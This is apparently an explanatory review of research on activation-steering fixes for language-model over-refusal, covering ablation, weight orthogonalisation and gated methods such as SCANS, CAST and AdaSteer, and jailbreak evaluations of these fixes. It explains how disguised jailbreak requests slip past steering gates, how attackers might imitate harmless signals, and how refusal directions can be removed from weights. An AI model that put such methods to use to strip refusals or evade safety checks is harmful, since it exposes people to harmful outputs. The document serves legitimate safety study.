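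The original study's judging methods were reasonable for their purpose. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used WildGuard to check whether replies to the harmful sets fully complied, and a phrase search for the harmless sets. Human raters also judged Llama 2 7B's replies to XSTest after ablation and found that it answered 85.2% of the harmless questions and none of the harmful ones. General ability barely changed, with scores on two question-answering benchmarks shifting by about a point or less.

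### Partial orthogonalisation as a safety dial

Full orthogonalisation (λ = 1) leaves some false refusals in place. At this setting, Llama 2 7B still refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, because the request shares a theme of violence with harmful ones. At λ = 0.8 it offered to help but advised against the idea, partly because it could harm the health of the fish. At λ = 0.6 it gave the steps. A phrase search would probably count the λ = 0.8 reply as an answer, even though it is unhelpful.

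A lower λ leaves more of v in the ablated vector and so removes more refusals of every kind. For Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues report these results:

| λ | OR-Bench requests answered | JailbreakBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 14.8% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 65.6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 89.8% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 96.1% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 59% |
| 0 | 100% | 46% |

Wang and colleagues consider λ = 0.8 a good compromise. Compared with full orthogonalisation, it gains 24 points on OR-Bench, while the model answers 4 more harmful requests per hundred, three times as many in total as before the fix. Lowering λ to 0.6 is a much worse trade-off, because it gains 6 more points but the model answers another 15 harmful requests per hundred. The dip at λ = 0 probably occurs because the selection procedure chooses a new vector for each λ, so the rows don't all describe one vector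 at different settings.

The right value of λ also depends on the model. In Llama 2 13B, compliance with harmful requests stayed low as λ fell, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that its two refusal vectors were already well separated. They suggest that heavy safety training had made this model refuse so readily that loosening its refusals slightly affects pseudo-harmful requests first. A developer therefore can't reuse a value of λ on another model without retesting it on harmful requests.

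Wang and colleagues also tried to compensate for lost refusals by adding the true-refusal vector v at one layer while ablating w′. They advise against this because stronger additions damaged general ability. In their Llama 2 7B results, however, the model with λ = 0.6 and an addition strength of 0.2 answered 75% of the OR-Bench requests and 4% of the JailbreakBench ones, slightly better on both than full orthogonalisation alone. It scored 42.6% on ARC-C, a test of science questions, compared with 43.3% for ablation alone and 44.9% for the unmodified model. But this is the best of 36 combinations, and its safety advantage is a single request, so the result would need confirming on new data.

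### Writing the removal into the weights

Ablation doesn't have to happen while the model runs. A transformer builds up each activation by addition, starting with a list of numbers for the token itself, to which the components of every layer add their outputs. Each component produces its output by multiplying some intermediate list x by a matrix of weights W. Removing the direction n from that output gives

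Wx − n(n·Wx) = (W − nnᵀW)x

where nᵀ is n written as a row, so that nnᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along n. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on the request. A developer can therefore compute

W′ = W − nnᵀW

once for every matrix that adds to the activations, including the table of starting values, and save the result. If none of the pieces has a component along n, their sum has none either. The edited model then behaves just as the original does when n is ablated at every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues devised this step, known as weight orthogonalisation, for the general refusal direction, and Wang and colleagues reuse it.

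The method counts as an inference-time fix because it needs no training and only a few hundred example requests. The term doesn't mean that the change is temporary. Once in the weights, the change takes no extra time or memory and stays with every copy of the model. Developers can't switch it off for one suspicious request, or reverse it from the edited weights alone, because ablation discards information. If they instead ablate the activations while the model runs, they can switch the ablation off for individual requests, which matters for adding a gate later.

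### How a disguised request can slip through

Full orthogonalisation preserves positions along v, but a model may also rely on other directions to refuse a harmful request. To illustrate this in two dimensions with invented numbers, let the true-refusal vector be (1, 0) and the false-refusal vector be (0.6, 0.8). The false-refusal vector's component along the true-refusal vector is 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. Ablating this direction sets the second coordinate, y, to zero and leaves the first, x, unchanged. Suppose the model refuses whenever x + y exceeds 1.

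| Request | Activation | x + y before | Response before | x + y after | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (1.2, 0.1) | 1.3 | Refuses | 1.2 | Refuses |
| Pseudo-harmful | (0.5, 0.7) | 1.2 | Refuses | 0.5 | Answers |
| Disguised harmful | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | Refuses | 0.6 | Answers |

The method works as intended on the first two rows. It also clearly improves on ablating the raw vector (0.6, 0.8), which would bring the plain harmful request down to 0.18 and make the model answer all three requests. Partial orthogonalisation falls in between. At λ = 0.8, the plain harmful request ends up at 0.985, just below the threshold, and the model answers it.

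The disguised request is different because the disguise has halved its x coordinate. Before the fix, the model refused it only because of y, which ablation removes for every request. Refusing whenever x exceeded 0.55 would still separate the disguised request from the pseudo-harmful one, but ablation doesn't adjust the model's threshold to make up for the missing y.

The two vectors are built from averages, so making them perpendicular separates what is typical of plain harmful requests from what is typical of falsely refused ones. This does not guarantee that the model will still refuse a harmful request that is far from the average, as disguised requests are likely to be.

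Wang and colleagues' evaluation could not have detected such a loss, because the harmful requests used to compute the vectors were plain, without jailbreaks, and so were both test sets, including the 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The evaluation does show that orthogonalisation matters, since the gap between 46.1% and 3.1% of harmful requests answered is far too large to be chance. In 2026, Goyal and Daumé tested the method on four newer models. It lowered the share of safe replies by 9 to 25 percentage points when they added jailbreaks to harmful requests, but changed the share on plain harmful requests by no more than 5 points in either direction.

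## Fixes that first check for harmless intent: SCANS and imitation

Unlike single vector ablation, *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) estimates whether a request is harmful before the model replies. It then subtracts a refusal vector from the activations if the request looks harmless and adds the same vector if it looks harmful.

### How SCANS chooses a direction

Cao and colleagues start with 64 harmful requests from AdvBench and 64 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. To get a refusal vector v at each layer, they take the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the request.

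SCANS steers only the model's middle layers, which were chosen by checking which output tokens the vectors make more likely. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vectors from layers 10 to 20 promoted tokens such as "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot", while those from earlier and later layers promoted unrelated fragments. Steering the early layers also ruined the model's language, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) from 8 to almost 3,000.

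The gate can't rely on the activation at the end of the request, because a model that is about to refuse a harmless request may represent it much like a harmful one. Cao and colleagues append an agreeable word such as "Sure" and record how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the added word. They expect this change, t, to differ between requests that the model can properly agree to and requests that it can't. The average of t over the 64 harmful examples gives a reference direction d. For a new request, the gate computes

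s = average over layers of cos(t, d)

where cos is the cosine similarity. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the steering is then

h′ = h − 3.5v if s is below 0.75

h′ = h + 3.5v otherwise

This is a strong intervention because it moves the activation by 3.5 times the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations. Two similar requests that score 0.74 and 0.76 end up further apart by seven times that distance, so the gate largely replaces the model's own judgement.

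### Results on plain requests

The table shows refusal rates before and after SCANS on two Llama 2 models and two versions of Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2.

| Model | XSTest harmless | OKTest harmless | XSTest harmful | AdvBench harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 100% → 93.5% | 100% → 99.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 99.8% → 98.9% |
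| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 97.4% → 99.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 3.3% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 99.8% → 99.8% |

SCANS reduced false refusals by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest. Cao and colleagues conclude that it does this without impairing the models' defences. On the harmful half of XSTest, however, the number of requests that the four models didn't refuse rose from 29 to 57 out of 800. Models that had refused fewer harmful requests to begin with refused more of them afterwards. Vicuna 7B's refusal rate rose from 76% to 98% on another set of 100 harmful questions. On the harmful half of XSTest, Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 90% to 95.6% and Gemma 2 9B's from 80% to 91.1%.

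The gain on Llama 3 is uncertain. Qi and colleagues found that the unmodified model refused all 200 of these questions, while Cao and colleagues found that it refused 90%. This difference between the two set-ups is larger than the gain. Cao and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases, although human raters gave similar rates for the two models they checked.

SCANS helped less on harder harmless requests. With it, Llama 2 7B still refused 60% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, down from 91%. SCANS also lowered this model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 47.2% to 40.5%, while the 13-billion-parameter models lost less than a point. For Vicuna 7B, the researchers used steering strengths from 1.5 to 3.5 depending on the test set. A developer couldn't choose the strength this way for live requests, which don't come from a known test set.

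Cao and colleagues also tested the gate alone on XSTest with Llama 2 7B. It caught 95% of the harmful questions, and 87.5% of the questions it flagged were harmful, so it missed about 10 harmful questions and flagged about 27 harmless ones. With the whole fix running, the model failed to refuse 13 harmful questions and refused 23 harmless ones. These totals are close, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the gate. Cao and colleagues also name misclassification as a cause of the lower refusal rate on harmful requests.

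Changing the gate's threshold trades one kind of error for the other, as these refusal rates for Llama 2 7B show.

| Threshold | XSTest harmless | XSTest harmful | AdvBench harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.65 | 46.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 lowers the refusal rate by 22.5 points on the harmful XSTest questions but by only 0.2 on AdvBench, which supplied the harmful examples for the reference direction. The gate seems to work best on harmful requests that resemble those examples. Disguised requests probably resemble them less, but the harmful sets that Cao and colleagues list contain only plain requests.

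### CAST and AdaSteer as gates

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, a similar gate designed mainly to make models refuse more. They compute a condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and the gate measures how closely a request's activation lines up with it. CAST adds a refusal vector if the result is on the harmful side of a threshold and otherwise leaves the model unchanged. With CAST, the open model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1%. Reversing the sign of the refusal vector makes the model refuse less on the selected requests, so the same gate can also be used to fix false refusals.

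Lee and colleagues choose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Later reimplementations in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) and *PatchBench* (2026) use the same criterion. F1 gives no extra weight to a missed harmful request, however much damage the answer might do. According to *C-ΔΘ*, CAST runs its check only while the model processes the prompt, so a wrong decision stands for the whole reply. AdaCD's switch instead makes a new decision at each of the first ten tokens.

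Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, replaced the yes-or-no decision with a graded one. AdaSteer uses two directions:

rejection direction = (mean of h over refused harmful requests) − (mean of h over answered harmful requests)

harmfulness direction = (mean of h over answered harmless requests) − (mean of h over answered harmful requests)

Despite its name, AdaSteer's harmfulness direction points towards harmless requests. A request's position along the rejection direction sets how strongly AdaSteer pushes towards refusal, and its position along the harmfulness direction sets how strongly AdaSteer pushes towards compliance. The compliance push also runs along the rejection direction, because it uses only the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction.

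Both parts are needed. Without the push towards refusal, Llama 3.1 8B resisted 39.6% of disguised harmful requests, down from 91.9%. Without the push towards compliance, it answered 74.4% of harmless XSTest and OKTest questions, down from 97.8%.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on seven known jailbreak attacks. The table gives the average share of disguised harmful requests that each model resisted.

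| Model | No fix | Self-CD | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 55.0% | 63.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 37.6% | 42.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 85.9% |

(The seven separate rates for unmodified Llama 3.1 average 44.6%, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.)

CAST helped on Llama 3.1 but made little difference on the other two models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CAST's gate, which is trained to separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, whereas jailbreaks are disguised as harmless requests. This is plausible, but they infer it from the final replies and don't report how often the gate failed. AdaSteer had the advantage of a small development set of jailbreaks, which didn't overlap with the test prompts.

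The results are less favourable when the methods are used to fix false refusals. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) compares them on five models. On Llama 2 7B, CAST raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts answered from 14.8% to 66.7%, and AdaSteer raised it to 75.7%. The share of plain harmful requests answered also rose, from 1.6% to 7.8% with CAST and to 5.3% with AdaSteer. On the other four models, it rose by 0.2 to 4.7 points with CAST and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with AdaSteer. The researchers were promoting a competing method, so they may not have found the best settings for CAST or AdaSteer.

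### How well the signals transfer

A gate learned from one collection of requests may fail on another. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested three gates on requests from datasets they hadn't used to build the gates: CAST's gate, one of their own, and Latent Guard, which compares each request with typical harmful and harmless examples.

CAST's gate flagged many ordinary maths problems as harmful, while Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts. With CAST, Llama 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. But in the 2025 comparison of fixes for false refusals, CAST lowered Llama 3.1's score on another maths test by only 1.2 points. The two results suggest that CAST's performance depends heavily on how a developer sets it up.

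AdaSteer also transferred unevenly between models. Kwon and colleagues found that it barely reduced Llama 3.1's maths accuracy but cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K to 7.4%. It also lowered Qwen2.5's refusal rate on the plain requests of JailbreakBench from 95% to 71%. Zhao and colleagues had reported large gains against jailbreaks on the same model, so a gate can improve refusals of disguised requests and still weaken refusals of plain ones. Some of the lost refusals may have been safe replies that didn't explicitly decline.

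The gate in ALTSTEER measures how closely a request's activations align with a refusal vector, averaged over all layers. If the average is above zero, the fix steers the model towards a refusal followed by a safe alternative. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. Kwon and colleagues chose a cautious gate to avoid changing responses to harmless requests. Of the requests it flagged, 96% were harmful on Llama 3.1 and 99% on Qwen2.5, but it missed 23.5% and 19.4% of the harmful ones. Using only the last layer would have cut the misses to 11.2% and 14.6%, but caused more false alarms.

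They also tested 200 harmful requests as the second turn of a conversation that began harmlessly. The share that the gate missed on Llama 3.1 rose from 7% to 10.5%. The increase is small, but the requests were still worded plainly.

### Imitating a harmless request

If a sign of harmless intent loosens refusal, an attacker can try to fake it. The easiest signs to fake are those the user writes, such as a job title or a stated purpose, so a fix that relies on these statements loosens refusal equally for honest and dishonest users.

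Signs in the activations are harder to fake because users can't set activations directly. But the model computes its activations from the user's text, so different wording can change how the gate classifies a request. An attacker who sees only replies would have to find such wording by trial and error. Someone with the model's weights has more information to guide that search, but less need to do it, since they can remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. Imitation therefore matters most for hosted models, where the company runs the fix and keeps the weights private.

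Zhao and colleagues measured how harmless existing jailbreaks look to a model. Among requests that Llama 3.1 answered, those from six of the seven attacks averaged between −64 and −75 on the rejection direction, where lower values mean further from refusal. Harmless requests averaged between −41 and −51. A gate that used only this direction would therefore rate requests from these six attacks as safer, on average, than harmless ones. On the harmfulness direction, all seven attacks looked less safe than harmless requests, averaging between −13 and −26, while harmless requests averaged between 6 and 18. A gate that uses a well-chosen direction can thus detect disguised requests that it would miss with another. These averages don't show how many individual requests would get through.

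This evidence comes from attacks developed before AdaSteer. A direct test of imitation would need attackers who know which fix is running and try to get harmful requests past its check. The main experiments reported for SCANS, CAST, AdaSteer and ALTSTEER include no such test. We can only infer that attackers could learn to imitate the sign a deployed fix checks for, but the inference is reasonable because ordinary jailbreaks already shift the activations far.

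### What a missed request costs

The harm from a gate's mistakes depends on what happens to the requests it misses. Suppose that a model without a fix complies with 5% of harmful requests. With a fix like SCANS, it complies with 2% of those the gate catches, because the fix tightens refusal, and with 60% of those the gate misses, because the fix loosens it. These numbers are invented for illustration. If the gate misses a share m, overall harmful compliance is

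0.02 × (1 − m) + 0.60 × m = 0.02 + 0.58m

The fix matches the unmodified model when this equals 0.05, which happens at a miss rate of about 5%. The table compares the fix with two other designs, assuming the model complies with 5% of any group of requests that the fix leaves alone.

| Design | 2% missed | 5% missed | 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten if flagged, otherwise leave unchanged | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
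| Tighten if flagged, otherwise loosen | 3.2% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Leave unchanged if flagged, otherwise loosen | 6.1% | 7.8% | 21.5% |

The design in the first row, which CAST and ALTSTEER use, can't make the model less safe when it misses a harmful request. ALTSTEER can therefore tolerate missing a fifth of them, but the same miss rate would be dangerous in a fix that loosens refusal for every request it doesn't flag. The first design doesn't reduce false refusals, though. The other two do, but both make the model less safe on each harmful request they miss, and only the tightening in the second row can offset that.

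The size of the offset depends on how often the unmodified model complies. If the model already refuses every harmful request in a test, tightening can't raise its refusal rate, and any miss can only lower it. This fits the SCANS results on XSTest, where Llama 2 7B started at a 100% refusal rate and lost 6.5 points, while Gemma 2 started at 80% and gained 11. In the test on Llama 2 7B, the gate missed 5% of the harmful questions, even though they were plain. That would be roughly the break-even rate in the example.

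An average miss rate can also understate the danger from a persistent attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random. An attacker who finds a disguise that reliably gets past the gate can reuse it for other requests. The miss rate for those requests is then close to 100%, and the model in the example complies with about 60% of them.

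## Five steering methods tested against jailbreaks

In February 2026, Goyal and Daumé at the University of Maryland published the most direct test of disguised requests. They ran five steering methods, including single vector ablation, on four models. Every method made every model easier to jailbreak, even where refusals of plain harmful requests held steady or improved.

Their framework is built around specificity, meaning that steering changes only the intended behaviour. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated skills such as arithmetic. Control specificity covers behaviour close to the target, so a fix for false refusals should leave justified refusals alone. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour is also preserved when the kind of input changes, in this case when jailbreaks are added. Earlier studies had often checked whether a steering vector still works on new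 data, but this does not establish robust specificity, because a vector can keep reducing false refusals on unfamiliar requests and still fail to preserve justified refusals under attack.

Goyal and Daumé's systematic comparison of steering methods under jailbreaks seems to be new. Their claim to the first systematic evaluation of specificity in steering is a little too broad, since *SteeringControl* (2025) had already measured the side effects of five steering methods on two of the same models.

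### How each method finds its vector

Four of the methods each compute a vector w from requests paired with replies, then add αw to the activations at one layer and one token position. The positive examples are pseudo-harmful and harmless requests followed by a helpful answer, and the negative examples are pseudo-harmful requests followed by a refusal.

- DiffMean takes the difference in means, positive minus negative.
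- LinearProbe trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses the classifier's weights as w.
- SSV (supervised steering vector) ignores the negative examples. Training adjusts w until adding it makes the model as likely as possible to write the replies in the positive examples.
- ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning) combines the training goals of LinearProbe and SSV, with a penalty that keeps the vector's effect sparse.

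The fifth method, PartialOR, is single vector ablation under another name, and it already uses harmful requests to protect justified refusals.

To make the comparison fair, Goyal and Daumé gave the other four methods "explicit control", which adds harmful requests followed by refusals to the positive examples. The effect is easiest to see for DiffMean. Let P be the mean activation of the answered examples, N the mean of the refused pseudo-harmful ones and H the mean of the refused harmful ones. Without explicit control, w = P − N. If refused harmful requests make up a share q of the positive examples, the vector becomes

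w′ = (1 − q)P + qH − N = (1 − q)(P − N) + q(H − N)

The first term is the old vector at reduced strength. The second term points from refused pseudo-harmful requests to refused harmful ones. The extra examples can change the direction of the push, but DiffMean has no gate, so it still applies the same push to harmful and harmless requests.

### Models, data and judges

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Goyal and Daumé used 256 training examples and 100 validation examples. The pseudo-harmful requests came from PHTest, the harmful ones from JailbreakBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

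For each model and method, the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the one at which compliance with pseudo-harmful requests most exceeded compliance with harmful requests on the validation data. Under this rule, answering one more harmful request counts as no worse than refusing one more harmless one. They did not use jailbreaks to choose the strengths, so the strengths were suited only to plain requests.

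For the jailbreak test, they put each of 25 prefixes from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts, in front of 100 harmful requests. They averaged all results over three runs.

In the evaluation, a reply to a pseudo-harmful request counts as compliance if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Safety on harmful requests is the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 does not label harmful. A garbled reply to either kind of request can therefore count as a success.

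### Losses on all four models

The table shows the results with explicit control. The "No fix" rows give starting levels, and the other rows give changes in percentage points. The first two columns of figures show compliance with pseudo-harmful requests, where a plus is an improvement. The last two show safety on harmful requests, where a minus means the model became less safe.

| Model | Method | PHTest | OR-Bench (hard) | Plain harmful | Harmful with jailbreak |
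|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No fix | 84% | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| | DiffMean | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
| | LinearProbe | +10 | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| | SSV | +4 | −21 | +1 | −19 |
| | ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | −3 | −23 |
| | PartialOR | +9 | +57 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No fix | 84% | 52% | 88% | 60% |
| | DiffMean | +10 | +34 | −2 | −16 |
| | LinearProbe | +10 | +38 | −3 | −14 |
| | SSV | +4 | −2 | +5 | −5 |
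| | ReFT-r1 | +10 | +38 | −3 | −18 |
| | PartialOR | +7 | +35 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No fix | 68% | 64% | 95% | 92% |
| | DiffMean | +32 | +31 | −8 | −15 |
| | LinearProbe | +29 | +25 | −8 | −8 |
| | SSV | +16 | +2 | −3 | −9 |
| | ReFT-r1 | +28 | +24 | −7 | −11 |
| | PartialOR | +28 | +28 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No fix | 63% | 35% | 92% | 60% |
| | DiffMean | +18 | +19 | +4 | −16 |
| | LinearProbe | +11 | +15 | +4 | −12 |
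| | SSV | +14 | +16 | +4 | −16 |
| | ReFT-r1 | +15 | +18 | +4 | −15 |
| | PartialOR | +9 | +20 | +4 | −10 |

Goyal and Daumé conclude that steering largely preserves safety on plain harmful requests. That is fair for Qwen and Gemma but overstates how well some methods do on the two Llama models. Unsafe replies rose from 3% to 13% on Llama 3.1 8B with LinearProbe, and from 5% to 13% on Llama 3.2 3B with either DiffMean or LinearProbe. They acknowledge these cases as exceptions.

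Their discussion of jailbreaks gives relative percentages, which are easy to confuse with percentage points. A fall in safety from 55% to 25%, for example, is a loss of 30 points, or 55% of the starting value. The next table lists the two separately and adds the attack success rate, defined here as the share of unsafe replies.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Safety lost, in points | Relative loss as published |
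|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 64–75% | 19–30 | 35–55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 45–58% | 5–18 | 20–30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 16–23% | 8–15 | 8–16% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 50–56% | 10–16 | 17–27% |

Llama 3.2 3B started with the fewest successful attacks, but steering doubled or nearly tripled them, which was the largest proportional increase of any model. It looks the least affected by the published measure, but the proportional increase is probably more relevant to a company whose model resists most jailbreaks.

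The published range for Qwen leaves out SSV, which lost only 5 points, or 8% of the starting value. A loss that small may not be distinguishable from chance, because the 2,500 test cases reuse the same 100 requests and 25 prefixes and so carry less information than 2,500 independent ones would. The small loss also doesn't show that SSV is safe, because some of its replies may have been too incoherent for Llama Guard 2 to label harmful. On Qwen, SSV cut the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 62% to 33% and raised perplexity from about 4 to 16. The chosen steering strength of 3 may have caused this degradation, because SSV trains its vector at a strength of 1.

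Outside that one case, scores on the general checks, MMLU and the arithmetic test GSM8K, changed by 8 points or less, and Goyal and Daumé found none of those changes statistically significant.

### Do larger gains bring larger losses?

Goyal and Daumé observe that the largest gains in compliance often coincide with the largest losses under jailbreaks. Their example is LinearProbe on Llama 3.1 8B, which had both the largest gain on PHTest and the largest loss under jailbreaks.

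When gains are measured on PHTest, methods that gain more also tend to lose more under jailbreaks. Across the five methods, the correlation between gain and loss is 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.95 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma, but only 0.48 for Llama 3.2 3B. The correlations are much less consistent on OR-Bench, at 0.64, 0.90, −0.20 and 0.43 respectively. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, PartialOR gained 57 points on OR-Bench and lost 25 under jailbreaks, while DiffMean gained only 15 and lost 28. Each correlation is based on only five methods, so none is precise.

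SSV on Llama 3.1 8B fits a trade-off worst of all, because it made the model refuse 21 points more of the OR-Bench requests and also lowered safety under jailbreaks by 19 points. Some of the damage may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Goyal and Daumé didn't include a random vector among their methods, so we can't tell how much of each loss comes from this general effect and how much from the push towards compliance.

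PartialOR performed best of the five overall. Averaged over the four models, it raised compliance on OR-Bench by 35 points, more than any other method, and raised safety on plain harmful requests by about 2 points. It reduced safety under jailbreaks by 14 points, compared with 16 to 19 for DiffMean, LinearProbe and ReFT-r1. SSV reduced it slightly less, by 12 points, but didn't reduce false refusals on OR-Bench on average.

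We would expect this result if orthogonalisation preserves refusals of typical plain harmful requests but not of requests that a disguise has moved away from the average. On Qwen, PartialOR raised safety by 5 points on plain requests but lowered it by 12 under jailbreaks, so the fix would have looked like a safety improvement in a test without jailbreaks.

Two details limit how far these figures apply to the original method. Goyal and Daumé describe intervening at one chosen layer and position, whereas Wang and colleagues ablated the vector everywhere. With PartialOR, Llama 3.1 8B also answered every hard OR-Bench request, although Wang and colleagues reached only 47.6% on Llama 3 8B with full orthogonalisation. A smaller λ, the newer model or the use of PHTest for training could explain the difference.

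### What explicit control added

Goyal and Daumé also ran DiffMean, LinearProbe, SSV and ReFT-r1 without the harmful examples. They report similar trends and no additional loss of safety. Across the models and these four methods, safety under jailbreaks fell by an average of 18.7 points without explicit control and 15.9 points with it.

That small advantage comes entirely from SSV. For the other three methods, the average losses were nearly the same, at 17.4 and 17.2 points. SSV's loss fell from 22.5 points to 12.3, but its average gain on PHTest also fell, from 16 points to 10, and on OR-Bench a 30-point gain became a 1-point loss. SSV has to find one vector that makes the model answer some requests and refuse others, and the compromise seems to have been a vector with a weaker effect on both.

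Explicit control didn't help much on plain harmful requests either, where the average loss was about 2 points with or without it. On Llama 3.1 8B, LinearProbe lost 1 point without explicit control and 10 points with it, though it also gained much more on OR-Bench with it. Adding refused harmful requests to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a steering vector will preserve refusals. The added requests were also plain, so they gave the methods no information about disguised ones.

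Goyal and Daumé consider also using jailbreaks to choose the vector or its strength, but warn that this may not protect against new attacks. AdaSteer's results suggest that the approach can work, at least against known kinds of attack.

### How much the starting level explains

Safety may fall further on disguised requests than on plain ones partly because it starts lower. Suppose refusal depends on a harm score and a threshold, as in the invented example in the first section. Raising the threshold by 0.8 standard deviations would lower safety from 97% to 86% on plain requests and from 55% to 25% under jailbreaks. With LinearProbe, Llama 3.1 8B ended at 87% and 25%. A uniform weakening of refusal could therefore produce that result without any special vulnerability to jailbreaks.

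Llama 3.2 3B allows a more direct check because it started at similar levels, 95% on plain requests and 92% under jailbreaks. The contrast is much smaller in this model. LinearProbe lowered both rates by 8 points, while ReFT-r1 lowered the rate by 7 points on plain requests and 11 under jailbreaks.

All five methods made Gemma slightly safer on plain harmful requests but less safe under jailbreaks, and PartialOR did the same to Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B. A uniform shift can't explain these results, so steering must have affected the two kinds of request differently.

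### The activation plot

Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on Qwen2.5 7B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each request. They used principal component analysis to reduce each request's activations from thousands of numbers to two, which they plotted. The two numbers are the request's positions along the direction in which the activations vary most and the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that.

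In the plot, harmful requests lie much closer to harmless ones when they have a jailbreak prefix. The plots for the other models look similar. Goyal and Daumé reason that the steering vectors increase compliance along directions that separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so they also increase compliance with a disguised harmful request that resembles a harmless one.

The four methods that add a vector shift plain harmful requests just as far as disguised ones. If the plot reflects what determines refusal, disguised requests start closer to the point where the model stops refusing, so the same shift moves more of them past it.

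But requests that are close together in a two-dimensional plot may not be close together in the model. Suppose activations had three coordinates, with harmless requests near (40, 10, 0) and disguised harmful ones near (40, 10, 6). If the first two coordinates vary far more across all the requests, the plot keeps only those two and the groups overlap. A rule that checks whether the third coordinate exceeds 3 would still separate them. *NeuroBreak* (2025) likewise argues that standard projections may not show the structure relevant to safety, and instead offers a plot with one axis fixed to a learned harmfulness direction.

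Other evidence is mixed on whether jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless to models. In most of the models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks weakened the representation of harmfulness at the end of the instruction, which supports Goyal and Daumé's reading. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge at certain layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. If so, a model could retain a usable signal that a request is harmful even when it no longer refuses the request, and a better-designed fix might use that signal.

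The choice of layer matters as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) has similar plots for Llama 2 7B, in which successful jailbreaks look harmless at layer 5 and harmful by layer 15. The type of attack may matter too. In the plots for Llama 3.1 8B in *TERM* (2026), some families of jailbreak overlap with harmless requests or lie close to them, while others form separate clusters.

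In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that target traits other than refusal, such as sycophancy. The more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it raised the attack success rate, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95 in five of six models. To test whether this overlap was a cause, they removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This typically shrank the vectors' effect on attack success by only 15 to 25%, which shows that the overlap is a cause but leaves most of the effect unexplained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

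### A second task with the same pattern

Goyal and Daumé repeated the whole evaluation on a task unrelated to harm. They steered the models to trust a supplied passage when it contradicts what the model has learned, for instance by naming a different winner of a 1994 basketball championship. Steering raised accuracy by 8 to 27 points on questions with a contradicting passage and changed it by at most 7 points on questions without a passage. Accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the passage was related to the question but irrelevant, such as one about the 1996 championship.

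Here too, the loss appeared only when the input changed in a way that the usual checks don't cover. The parallel with jailbreaks is loose, though, because this failure is close to the intended effect. A model that has learned to rely more on the passage it receives will also rely more on a bad one.

### Small models and fixed prefixes

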